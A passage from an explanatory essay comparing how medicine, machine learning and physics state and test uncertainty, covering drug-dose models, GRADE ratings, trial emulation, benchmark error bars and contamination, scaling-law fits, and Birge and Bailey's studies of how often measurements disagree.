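Those extremes are hard to believe, since they require every lost patient to recover in one arm and none in the other. But the calculation also shows that, for the benefit to disappear, the recovery rate would have to be 40 percentage points higher among the lost placebo patients than among the lost treated patients. Readers can judge whether that difference is plausible, which they cannot do from the interval of 5 to 15.

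A physicist would call the recovery rate among patients lost to follow-up a nuisance parameter without calibration data. The usual analysis fixes its value, while Manski allows every possible value. Investigators could get calibration data by tracing some of these patients, which would narrow the range without any assumption about the patients they traced.

### When a model of drug action predicts well

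Medicine also has mathematical models, and some of them predict accurately. Pembrolizumab is a cancer drug that patients originally received by infusion every three weeks. Its manufacturer wanted to double the dose and halve the number of visits. If the body clears a drug at a rate proportional to its concentration, then over repeated doses

average concentration = dose / (clearance × time between doses)

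where clearance is the volume of blood that the body clears of the drug per day. Doubling both the dose and the interval leaves the average unchanged, although the concentration rises higher after each infusion and falls lower before the next. Researchers used a more detailed model, based on 2,993 patients from five trials, to predict the full range of concentrations with 400 mg every six weeks.

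Regulators approved the new schedule based on this model and early results from a trial. *Pembrolizumab 400 mg every 6 weeks as first-line therapy for advanced melanoma* (Cohen, Rapoport and colleagues, 2024) reports that concentrations in the trial's 101 patients lay within the model's 90% prediction intervals. Tumours shrank substantially or disappeared in 50.5% of patients (95% interval 40.4% to 60.6%).

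The model predicted drug concentrations, not whether patients would benefit. To judge benefit, researchers relied on earlier trials in which doses over at least a fivefold range had worked about equally well. The predicted concentrations could therefore be well off without much effect on the expected benefit. The trial had no comparison group, so it could not have detected a small loss of benefit.

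Predictions are harder when a model has to cover more steps. *Prospectively predicting BPaMZ phase IIb/III trial outcomes using a translational mouse-to-human platform* describes a model that used mouse experiments to predict how well a combination of tuberculosis drugs would work in people. The model overestimated how well patients would do in a mid-stage trial, but accurately predicted how well the combination cleared the bacteria in a later one.

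Cholesterol researchers have a simpler quantitative rule. Interviewed in *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray* (Campbell, 2026), the cardiologist Kausik Ray said that lowering LDL cholesterol by 38 mg/dL reduces risk by 22%. He trusts the rule for enlicitide, a new drug that regulators approved before anyone had tested whether it prevents heart attacks. He reasons that lowering LDL in five different ways has already reduced cardiovascular disease. Genetic evidence supported lipoprotein(a) as a target, but pelacarsen's trial was the first to test whether a drug aimed at it prevents heart attacks and strokes.

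Another test of such predictions is under way. *Role of Inflammatory Biomarkers in Peripheral Arterial Disease* describes a simulation of 204,691 virtual patients taking inclisiran, another drug that lowers LDL. The simulation predicted fewer heart attacks and strokes, and 7.1% fewer cardiovascular deaths over five years. In November 2026 the manufacturer, Novartis, announced that inclisiran had significantly reduced major cardiovascular events in a trial of more than 16,000 people. *Twice Yearly Inclisiran Cuts MACE Risk in First siRNA Outcomes Trial* (Steinzor, 2026) reports that Novartis is withholding the size of the reduction until 2027, so the announcement confirms only the direction of the prediction so far.

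The successful predictions relied on links that researchers had already measured in people, such as how fast the body clears pembrolizumab. The doctors who prescribed the CAST drugs knew that the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats and that extra heartbeats were associated with sudden death, but they had not tested whether suppressing the beats prevented deaths. Expressing that untested link as an equation would not have prevented their mistake.

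### Grading what nobody can calculate

Doctors have to make decisions even when nobody can quantify the uncertainty. Many panels that write medical guidelines use GRADE, a system that rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. *Core GRADE 4* (2025), part of a new guide to the system, explains that evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating, while evidence from non-randomised studies of treatments starts with a low one.

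A panel can then lower the rating because of a risk of bias, inconsistent results, imprecision or signs that researchers have left unfavourable studies unpublished. It can also lower the rating for indirectness, which *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues) covers. Evidence is indirect if the patients, treatments or outcomes in the studies differ from those the panel wants to know about. For example, evidence that a drug suppresses extra heartbeats would be only indirect evidence that it prevents deaths. A panel can raise the rating of a well-conducted non-randomised study if the effect is large.

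GRADE therefore accounts for most of what a trial's interval omits, but it does so through a panel's judgement. If the panel lowers its rating because the trials enrolled younger patients, the published interval stays the same width. A rating of "moderate" also has no stated coverage, so nobody can check it as they can a 95% interval. In *Why Core GRADE is needed*, Guyatt (2025) presents the new guide as an aid to judgement and says it was needed because 20 years of papers had left the guidance out of date and poorly organised.

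### Predicting the effect in a new setting

One of these omissions can become a number if researchers have run similar trials in several places. A meta-analysis combines the trials to estimate their average effect, μ, and the standard deviation of the true effects between trials, τ. A confidence interval for μ shows how well researchers know the average. A doctor at another hospital needs a prediction interval for the true effect in a new setting, which *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* gives as

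μ ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of μ, and t is a multiplier that depends on the number of trials. This multiplier is somewhat larger than 1.96 to allow for uncertainty about τ.

Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by an average of 5 units across ten trials, with a standard error of 0.8, and that τ is 2. The 95% confidence interval is 3.4–6.6, but the prediction interval is 0–10. With 40 such trials and a standard error of 0.4, the confidence interval would narrow to 4.2–5.8. The prediction interval would still be wide, at 0.9–9.1, because more trials give a better estimate of the variation between settings but do not reduce it.

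Yarkoni wanted psychologists to make this calculation for new materials. The formula assumes that true effects are normally distributed, which is hard to check with ten trials. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* (Mátrai, Kói and colleagues, 2026) describes the prediction interval as an interval for a similar new study. If all the trials took place in large city hospitals, the formula cannot be used to calculate how much more uncertain the effect would be in a village clinic.

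### Observational studies and the trials they imitate

When a trial is impossible or too expensive, researchers can compare the outcomes of patients whose doctors chose their treatment. Because these patients were not randomised, the researchers have to adjust for known differences between the groups. In target trial emulation, they write down the trial they would have liked to run, including who could enter and when follow-up would start, and apply its rules to existing medical records. If someone has also run the real trial, they can measure how far the emulation's result differs from the trial's.

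*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 emulations with the trials they imitated, nearly all of which tested drugs. The 62 closer emulations matched the trial's comparison treatment and outcome reasonably well and avoided several known mismatches.

| Measure | All 106 pairs | 62 closer imitations |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two estimates | 0.58 | 0.83 |
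| Difference small enough to be due to chance | 79% | 87% |
| Emulation's estimate inside the trial's 95% interval | 69% | 79% |

If both estimates in every pair were unbiased and measured the same effect, chance alone would explain the difference in about 95% of pairs, but it did so in only 79%. If the differences are normally distributed, the standard error of the difference would have to be about 1.6 times as large to reach 95%, or 1.3 times as large for the closer imitations. Some of the extra disagreement comes from differences between the patients. In two studies based largely on American veterans' records, for example, almost 99% of the patients were men, compared with 66% in the trial.

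On average, the emulations gave relative risks only 3% lower than the trials, but errors in opposite directions partly cancel out in this average. Their relative risks were 24% lower for blood clots in the veins and 20% higher for respiratory outcomes, although those figures come from only nine and five pairs, respectively. *Target trial emulation studies in oncology* reports agreement in 6 of 10 pairs in cancer research.

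Careful design removes some errors. Immortal time bias, for example, arises when researchers count the time before patients start a treatment as time on it. Patients must survive that long to start the treatment, so it looks safer than it is. Wang and colleagues describe a Swedish study of kidney dialysis that agreed with the corresponding trial when researchers imitated the trial's timing. Older methods with biases of this kind, applied to the same records, reversed the result.

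The comparisons may still be too favourable, because all the emulations were done after the trial results had been published, so the researchers knew what they were trying to reproduce. Only 35% of the studies had a publicly registered plan. Lars Hemkens and colleagues had earlier reviewed observational studies published before the corresponding trials. In 16 comparisons of death rates, those studies markedly overestimated the benefits of treatment.

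## Machine learning: exactly specified systems, informally stated claims

Doctors can show that a drug works without knowing how it acts in the body. Machine learning researchers, by contrast, know every rule that a neural network follows, because they wrote the code, and they can record every number inside it. But the claims they test are usually informal. For example, "this method improves reasoning" leaves as many choices open as "flavanols improve memory".

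### The system and the claim

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, often billions of them. In its simplest form, training repeats one small step:

new θ = θ − η × ∇L(θ)

θ stands for all the parameters, and the loss L measures how badly the network does on its training data. ∇L(θ) describes how L changes with each parameter, and η sets the size of the step. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that nothing about this process is hidden, whereas scientists who study other complex systems often have to infer the governing equations from observations. They think a theory is hard to develop because the parameters interact in complex ways and nobody has a simple description of the training data.

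Researchers therefore can't calculate how well a network will solve maths problems, so they train it and test it on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. To test the claim about reasoning, they must choose a network, a version of the method, a benchmark and the settings for the test. The training equation doesn't determine these choices, because it contains no term for reasoning. A hypothesis about a system can be informal even when researchers have a complete mathematical description of the system.

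### An interval for one score

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, each based on a real problem in one of 12 open-source projects. Suppose a model solves 400 of them, or 80%. If the tasks were a random sample and independent of one another, the standard error would be

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 1.8 percentage points

and the 95% interval would be 80% ± 3.5 points.

*LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), a guide to testing models that screen abstracts for literature reviews, notes that sampling error is meaningless when researchers have results for every item they care about. The ±3.5 points therefore apply to a population of similar tasks beyond the benchmark, but the 500 tasks are not a random sample from that population.

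The tasks aren't independent either, since a model that knows one project well may solve many of its tasks. Suppose each project supplied about 42 tasks, and results within a project had a correlation of 0.05. The variance would then be about three times as large (1 + 41 × 0.05), and the interval would be about ±6 points. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that the usual correction for such groups gives standard errors that are too small when there are few groups. Questions that all come from one source can't show how much results vary between sources.

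Bowyer and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, advise against using intervals like the one above for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. In an extreme case, if a model answers all 30 questions on a benchmark correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero.

### Seeds, settings and training runs

A language model writes an answer piece by piece, using random numbers to choose among probable continuations. Researchers can repeat a test with a different seed, the starting point for the random numbers. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues did this 20 times for nine small models in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025). One of their benchmarks was the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition with 30 questions, so each question was worth 3.3 percentage points.

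The researchers also varied the computers, the testing software, and two settings (temperature and top-p) that control how often a model chooses a less probable continuation. Models trained to follow instructions did worse without the conversational format used in their training. Users who reach a model through a company's servers have even less control. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) reports that a provider's model gave varying results even with a fixed seed.

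Training is random too, because the initial parameters and the order of the data depend on a seed. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can improve a small language model, reports the spread of results over three training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the same training recipe with different seeds and found that the variation was about twice the error bar usually quoted.

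| Source of variation | Measured size | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Seed at test time | Up to 15 points on the 2024 AIME | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Temperature | Up to 15 points | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Top-p | Up to 8 points | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Computers used for the test | Up to 8 points | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Testing software | No difference for one model; 4.5 points for another | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
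| Training seed | Standard deviation mostly 1 to 3 points; 6.9 at most | *ParetoRSI-Gym* |

The choice of benchmark can matter as much as any of these. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared LIMR, a model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, with the model it started from. LIMR scored 10.0 points higher on the 2024 AIME but 0.9 points lower on the 2025 AIME. Across their six benchmarks, its gains had a standard deviation of about 6 points. They saw this pattern in several models trained by reinforcement learning and attributed it to overfitting, meaning that the methods suited familiar tests better than new ones.

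The claim determines which of these sources belong in an interval. Suppose a new training method raises a model's score on 500 tasks from 77% to 80%. The new model solves 35 tasks that the old one failed, and fails 20 that the old one solved. Suppose also that scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the true gain varies between benchmarks with a standard deviation of 4 points.

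| Claim | Uncertainty included | 95% interval for the gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The new model is better than the old one at tasks like these | Tasks | 0.1 to 5.9 |
| The method produces models that are better at tasks like these | Tasks and training seeds | −3.3 to 9.3 |
| The method improves reasoning | Tasks, training seeds and benchmarks | −7.0 to 13.0 |

A statistically significant result supports only the first claim. The third also requires deciding which benchmarks measure reasoning, a question of construct validity.

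### A proposal from particle physics

In 2019, Forde and Paganini proposed that machine learning researchers treat such variation as physicists do, by estimating nuisance parameters from separate data and including them in the likelihood. Their nuisance parameters included the data set, the initial parameters and the hyperparameters (settings researchers choose before training).

Their example was a new activation function, the rule that determines each unit's output in a network. Researchers would first predict how much it should improve performance. They would then test existing networks on separate but similar data sets, to learn how much results vary for other reasons. Finally, they would fit

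observed performance = baseline + μ × predicted improvement

A value of μ = 0 means the new function does nothing, and μ = 1 means it does everything the hypothesis predicted.

If the inventors of the training method above had predicted a gain of 5 points, the interval of −3.3 to 9.3 would give μ = 0.6, with a range from −0.7 to 1.9. The experiment could not distinguish a useless method from one that works exactly as predicted. Forde and Paganini suspected that many published claims of record performance had the same problem. They recommended that researchers make rough, cautious allowances until the field agreed on better ones, and suggested a workshop that would accept studies before anyone knew the results.

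Researchers have adopted parts of this. In the paper checklist reproduced in *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), they report whether their main results have error bars, which sources of variation the bars include and how they calculated them. But they can satisfy the checklist with error bars that cover only one source, as long as they state this. The developers of the reasoning models that Hochlehnert and colleagues examined also followed different practices, averaging anywhere from 1 to 64 runs and using different temperatures and software.

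Some reported gains disappeared when these models were retested under common conditions. For Open-RS, the reported gains from reinforcement learning were 10 to 15 points. In the retest, its three versions averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 28.7% for the model they started from, and none of the differences was significant. DeepScaleR, which started from the same model, reached 37.0%.

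With ten runs of each model, the standard error of DeepScaleR's 8.3-point gain is 2.6 points if only the test seed varies. With one run of each, it would have been 8.2 points, so even this real gain would have been hard to distinguish from chance. Training on worked solutions from stronger models gave more consistent improvements. These results come from small models available in early 2025, so they do not show how well reinforcement learning works in the much larger models released since.

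The predicted improvement is the harder part of the 2019 proposal. Repeated runs can show how much scores vary for irrelevant reasons, but the claim "this method improves reasoning" does not specify a value to multiply by μ.

### One set of answers, several scores

Researchers can also change a result considerably by summarising the same answers differently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that have the same logic but different details, such as names, order or layout.

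The team asked each model every question six times. If a model is right c times out of six, there are several ways to score it:

- **Single try:** c/6
- **At least one of four tries:** 1 − C(6 − c, 4)/C(6, 4)
- **All four of four tries:** C(c, 4)/C(6, 4)

C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from c. A model that is right five times out of six scores 83% on the first measure, 100% on the second and 33% on the third.

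The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Two other measures used 16 answers per family of questions, with four tries at each question. All five models scored 100% when only one of the 16 answers had to be correct, and they averaged 86% when all 16 did. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind when all 16 had to be correct.

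Some widening is inevitable because small error rates compound. If errors were independent, a model that was right 97.8% of the time would answer all 16 correctly in 70% of families (0.978¹⁶). GPT-6.2 Astra had that single-try score but answered all 16 correctly in 92.4% of families, because it failed the same few questions almost every time and rarely failed any others. A single-try score therefore does not determine how consistent a model is.

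Small changes to a question could also greatly change the failure rate. In one family, the models failed one variant in 78 of 108 attempts and the other three questions in only 11 of 324. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did better when it reasoned longer, answering all 16 correctly in 35.3% of families at low effort and 67.6% at its highest setting. The team counted refusals as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score from 67.4% to 63.0%.

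Kelly and colleagues give 95% intervals for all these scores. For consistency, the intervals of the five best models extend 4 to 6 points either side of the score. They account for the uncertainty from having only 136 families, but not for the choice of measure. That choice depends on how people will use the model. Someone who can check several attempts needs only one to be right, while an automated process that nobody supervises needs consistency. The scores are also a poor guide to how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the team kept only questions that at least one model had failed.

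### Faulty tests and remembered answers

All the intervals above assume that the marking is correct and that the models have not seen the answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that neither assumption held for SWE-bench Verified, on which the best score at the time was 80.9%.

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task independently, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one test required a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentioned. In another 26, the tests checked for features outside the description.

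Those 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the other tasks but none of these would score 83.6%, only slightly more than the best model did. The share of faulty tasks among the 362 unaudited tasks could be quite different, because OpenAI chose the audited tasks for their difficulty.

Some models had also seen the answers. The tasks come from public code that companies use for training, and every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which account for 6.2 points of its score. On one task, its written reasoning included a detail from the software's release notes that the tests required but the task description left out.

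Faulty tests lower a score, and memorized answers raise it. Both are systematic errors, and the ±3.5 points calculated earlier includes neither. Since two models may have been trained on different answers, even a comparison between them could be wrong.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-bench Pro, on which it found fewer and milder signs of memorized answers. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. The group uses only the 484 tasks it could validate on its own computers. Leaving out the other 16 could by itself change a score of 80% to anything between 79.3% and 82.6%.

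Other benchmarks have similar faults. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, and found that 16 of the official answers were wrong or physically impossible. Audits like these help calibrate a benchmark by finding its errors.

### Scaling laws

Machine learning researchers do have some hypotheses that predict numbers. The best known are scaling laws, which relate a network's loss to its size and the amount of training data. For a language model, the loss measures how badly it predicts the next token, a word or part of a word. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to the results:

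L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The second term is the loss added because the model is finite, and the third is the loss added because the data are finite.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and fitted the formula again. They obtained

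L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N⁰·³⁴⁷⁸ + 2085.43/D⁰·³⁶⁵⁸

For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, this gives a loss of about 1.97. That is a point prediction, and anyone who can afford to train the model can check it.

In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. Extrapolation is less reliable when the initial models are few or small. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), researchers could extrapolate across a factor of ten. Beyond that, predictions from separate sets of 128 training runs diverged, because small sampling errors in the fit grew with distance. Most of the disagreement came from E, which is hard to estimate from small models.

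Hoffmann's team used its formula to decide how to divide a fixed amount of computing power C between model size and data. If training cost is proportional to N × D, the best model size grows in proportion to Cᵃ, where

a = β/(α + β)

The team reported a confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for a. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a as 0.513 with a standard error of 0.018, which implies an interval about 50 times as wide. They calculated that an interval as narrow as the published one would have required about 600,000 training runs.

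This happened because Hoffmann's team had averaged the fitting errors over the data points instead of adding them up. The value the fitting program was minimizing became so small that the program stopped before it reached the best answer. The team calculated its confidence interval by refitting the formula to many resampled versions of the data, and the program stopped early each time. The estimates hardly moved from their starting values, so they looked extremely precise.

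The two fits give similar losses for the 70-billion-parameter model, 1.92 and 1.97, but the original fit implies that developers should use about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the corrected fit implies about 20. Hoffmann's team had also estimated the ratio in two other ways, both of which gave about 20, and had used that figure to build its own large model, Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed that the main advice still applies when researchers vary the analysis.

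Using a mathematical formula did not prevent a badly wrong error bar, and it still leaves researchers with choices about how to analyze the data. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, finds that different choices of formula, training and fitting method can lead to significantly different conclusions, and that papers often omit the details needed to repeat the work. But the formula did make the wrong error bar easier to find. All three of the team's methods estimated the same number, so readers could see that the results disagreed, and outsiders could check the calculation from a chart.

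Researchers fit scaling laws to data rather than deriving them from the training rule. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a fitted curve does not identify a mechanism, and recommends testing the curve on larger training runs left out of the fit. Scaling laws predict loss, so predicting how well a model will reason requires a second link, from loss to reasoning, like the link from drug concentration to benefit in the pembrolizumab case.

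### Towards a theory of deep learning

Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws to Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Ohm's law of electric current. They think a theory they call "learning mechanics" will eventually explain such regularities from first principles. It would make quantitative predictions about averages, such as a network's overall performance, rather than track every parameter. It would also specify where those predictions stop working.

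Simon and colleagues point to simplified networks whose training mathematicians can solve exactly, and to theory that helps researchers tune hyperparameters on a small network and transfer them to a large one. The second result is already useful in practice because it reduces the trial and error needed to set one of Forde and Paganini's nuisance parameters. Still, they acknowledge that theory has little influence on everyday work and that researchers discovered most training methods by trial and error. *Quick Paper Review*, a response to their paper, describes widespread pessimism about deep learning theory, including among academics who used to work on it.

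Another approach is to do better experiments without waiting for a general theory. The workshop *Scientific Methods for Understanding Deep Learning (Sci4DL)* at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, promotes controlled experiments that test specific hypotheses. Its organisers argue that mathematical proofs about training have so far covered only overly simplified cases. Forde and Paganini similarly advised researchers to measure the main effects first and leave any "Theory of Everything" for later.

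### Progress without theory

Many researchers would reply that the field has done very well without a theory or a full error budget. They share code and test rival methods on public benchmarks, so they can quickly copy what works. Some of the resulting achievements do not depend on a benchmark's error bar. Kelly and colleagues mention gold-medal performance in the world finals of a university programming contest and computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Simon and colleagues add that engineers built steam engines before physicists developed thermodynamics.

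The statistician Leo Breiman stated this view in general terms in 2001. According to *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*, he distinguished between statisticians who use simple models to explain how data arise and those who accept any model that predicts well, however complicated. He thought his profession had concentrated too much on the first approach, and that this had led to irrelevant theory and doubtful conclusions.

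This is a strong argument when prediction is the goal. If researchers draw test cases at random from the cases they care about, they can calculate a valid interval for a model's accuracy without knowing how the model works. Openness also helps researchers correct mistakes. Hochlehnert and colleagues could retest published models because the developers had released them. Rankings can also be more stable than scores. When Kelly and colleagues counted refusals and other missing answers as correct, only three pairs of models, each adjacent in the ranking, changed places.

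The argument is weaker for claims about particular methods. Suppose a company makes ten changes to its training and the new model scores 20 percentage points higher on a fresh set of tasks. The company has good evidence that the new model is better, but some of the changes may have done nothing or made it worse. To find out which, researchers would have to test the changes separately, and the individual effects could easily be smaller than the variation between training runs. Anyone who claims that one of the changes improves reasoning needs to know its separate effect, although a developer who only wants a better model may not.

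Benchmark-driven research is not entirely free of theory either. The philosopher Mel Andrews (2025) argues that machine learning cannot draw conclusions from data without some conceptual or theoretical assumptions, and that the ideal of theory-free science has damaged research that uses machine learning. SWE-bench Verified, for example, relied on the assumption that a program has fixed a fault if and only if it passes the project's tests. Engineers had to read the tasks one by one to find out how often that was false.

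## How well stated error bars hold in physics, medicine and psychology

Scientists can test an error bar by measuring the same quantity again, even though nobody can inspect every assumption behind it. If the stated uncertainties are right, repeated measurements should differ by about as much as those uncertainties imply. If they differ by much more, some of the uncertainties are probably too small. The test does not require knowing the true value, so it works in any field where several teams have measured the same thing.

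### Birge's ratio

The physicist Raymond Birge put this test into a formula in 1932. Suppose k experiments give the results x₁ to xₖ, with standard errors s₁ to sₖ. Their weighted average, x̄, gives each result a weight of 1/s², so precise results count for more. Birge's ratio is

R = [(x₁ − x̄)²/s₁² + … + (xₖ − x̄)²/sₖ²] / (k − 1)

Each term compares a result's distance from the average with that result's standard error. If the error bars are right and every experiment measures the same value, R averages 1.

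Suppose three laboratories report 99, 100 and 101, each with a standard error of 1. The average is 100, the terms add up to 2, and R is 2/2, or 1. If the laboratories report 98, 100 and 102 with the same standard errors, R is 8/2, or 4. The error bars would have to be twice as long (√4) to account for the spread. If the error bars were correct, R would be at least 4 by chance in about 2% of sets of three results.

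A high ratio can also mean that the experiments measured different values. A teaching method may work better in some schools than in others, whereas a muon has the same mass in every laboratory. Medical researchers usually report the ratio as I² = 1 − 1/R, which estimates the share of the variation between trials that chance does not explain.

### Particle physics and social science

Psychologists have often assumed that results in physics agree with one another much better than results in psychology do. Hedges (1987), in *How Hard Is Hard Science, How Soft Is Soft Science?*, pointed out that this assumption could be checked, because reviewers in both fields calculated essentially the same statistic.

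For physics, he used reviews by the Particle Data Group, which collects measurements of particle properties. He included every stable particle whose mass or lifetime had been measured in at least ten studies, which gave him 13 reviews. For social science, he chose 13 reviews on subjects such as sex differences in spatial ability, school desegregation, and whether teachers' expectations affect children's IQ.

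| | Particle physics | Social science |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of studies per review | 13.9 | 32.1 |
| Average R, all studies | 2.11 | 2.09 |
| Median R, all studies | 1.62 | 1.61 |
| Reviews with significant disagreement, by Hedges's count | 6 of 13 | 6 of 13 |
| Studies discarded | 34% | 4.3% |
| Average R after discarding | 1.43 | 1.32 |

An average ratio of 2.1 means that error bars in both fields would have to be about 45% longer to match the spread of results. The count for social science should probably be seven, because Hedges also lists a review of mental rotation whose results would disagree that much by chance only 2.4% of the time.

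The Particle Data Group leaves out studies with preliminary or poor data, and sometimes results that disagree with the others. Social scientists usually keep every study, so Hedges removed outliers himself. He repeatedly dropped the study whose removal most reduced the disagreement, and stopped once the rest agreed well or he had removed 20% of them. Social science reached a similar level of agreement to particle physics with far fewer discards. This is weak evidence that social science's results were better, because Hedges chose the discards purely to improve agreement.

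The comparison favoured social science in other ways too. Hedges picked some of the social science reviews because they used rigorous methods or he had the data. In six of them, he let the expected effect vary with some feature of the studies, such as the participants' age, and counted only the disagreement that remained. He offered the comparison as an illustration and thought a strong conclusion would need more data.

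Still, particle physics does not seem unusually inconsistent for a physical science. Birge found an average ratio of about 10 for measurements of atomic weights. Hedges also describes two sets of measurements of how well the metal gadolinium conducts heat, made by the same laboratory on the same sample two years apart. Their stated accuracies were 1% and 0.5%, but they differed by up to 500% at high temperatures.

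Hedges acknowledged that none of the 26 reviews was mainly a test of a point prediction. Experiments can agree with one another and still conflict with a theory, as measurements of the muon did for years. The psychologist George Howard replied that predictive accuracy should count alongside consistency in judging whether a science is hard or soft, and described recent improvements in how well psychological theories predict. Many psychological theories predict only the direction of an effect, which gives physics an advantage in prediction that Birge's ratio does not measure.

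### Forty-one thousand measurements

Bailey made a much larger comparison in 2017, using about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. Each quantity had at least five independent measurements with stated uncertainties. The medical data came from trial reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, and the physics data came from standard compilations. He also included studies in which many laboratories measured the same quantity, often in samples of the same material, without knowing what answer to expect.

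For every pair of measurements, x₁ ± u₁ and x₂ ± u₂, he divided the difference by its combined uncertainty:

z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

Here u is a standard uncertainty, equivalent to one standard error. The table shows how often z exceeded 2, 3 and 5.

| | More than 2 | More than 3 | More than 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from a normal distribution | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.00006% |
| Medicine | 18% | 7.4% | 2.0% |
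| Particle physics | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 8.2% | 3.3% |
| Fundamental constants | 22% | 14% | 7.8% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 23% | 12% |

Stated error bars are almost as reliable in medicine as in physics, but in both fields the differences between measurements are far from the normal distribution that researchers usually assume. An interval containing 95% of the differences would have to extend 3.5 combined standard uncertainties in medicine, 3.7 in particle physics and 4.0 in nuclear physics, instead of the 1.96 expected from a normal distribution.

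The medical figure may make medical researchers' error bars look worse than they are. A drug can have different effects in different populations, so two trials can disagree even when both error bars are right. In Bailey's medical data, I² averaged about 40%, which corresponds to a Birge ratio of about 1.7. The largest inconsistency was among trials measuring fever after whooping cough vaccines, which studied different populations and defined minor side effects differently.

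### Heavy tails

These distributions have heavy tails, so extreme disagreements are much more common than a normal distribution implies. Lengthening every error bar by the same factor would not remove the heavy tails. If medical errors followed a normal distribution and researchers had made all their error bars a third too short, about 18% of pairs would differ by more than two standard uncertainties, as in the table. Only 0.08% would differ by more than five, but the actual figure is 25 times as high.

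Bailey found that Student's t distributions fit the data much better than a normal distribution. For large z, the chance that two measurements differ by more than z standard uncertainties falls roughly as 1/z^ν, where ν was between about 1.6 and 3.3 for the main groups of data. If ν is 2, doubling z only divides the chance by four. In nuclear physics, for example, 3.3% of pairs differ by more than five standard uncertainties and 0.9% by more than ten.

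His explanation starts with the checks that researchers make by changing an experiment's conditions. Large hidden errors are more likely to show up in these checks, but some survive because the checks are never fully independent. Suppose a measurement has N truly independent checks, and possible errors of size t become rarer in proportion to 1/tᵃ. Bailey shows that the exponent is then approximately

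ν = N − 1 + a

The low values of ν in the data would mean that most measurements have very few independent checks. This is plausible, but he assumed the formula for rare errors, partly because failures in power grids, software and spacecraft follow similar patterns. Leaving out measurements from before 2000 made little difference in most fields, so he did rule out the simpler explanation that old and careless work causes the tails.

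Some of the extreme results were plain mistakes. In one comparison of radioactivity in water, a laboratory reported 139,352 ± 0.82 when the true value was about 31. Others came from careful work. *Why outliers are good for science* (Bailey, 2018) describes a 1996 measurement of Newton's gravitational constant by Germany's national measurement institute that differed from the accepted value by 65 standard uncertainties. It took eight years to find the probable cause, which was variations in the electrical properties of a new component.

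### Faster improvement in physics

Physicists reduce their uncertainties faster than medical researchers do. In Bailey's data, uncertainties in nuclear and particle physics halve about every 15 years. A new nuclear measurement typically has half the uncertainty of the best earlier one. A new medical result typically has about 1.6 times the uncertainty of the best earlier one, because greater precision requires many more patients, which is expensive.

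As a result, physicists can often wait for a better measurement to confirm or refute a surprising claim, and can use a threshold as strict as five sigma. Doctors may have to act on a result that nobody will measure more precisely for years. But rapid progress also brings new methods, each of which can introduce unfamiliar errors. Bailey suggests that this may be why physics often has heavier tails than medicine.

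### How results can agree and still be wrong

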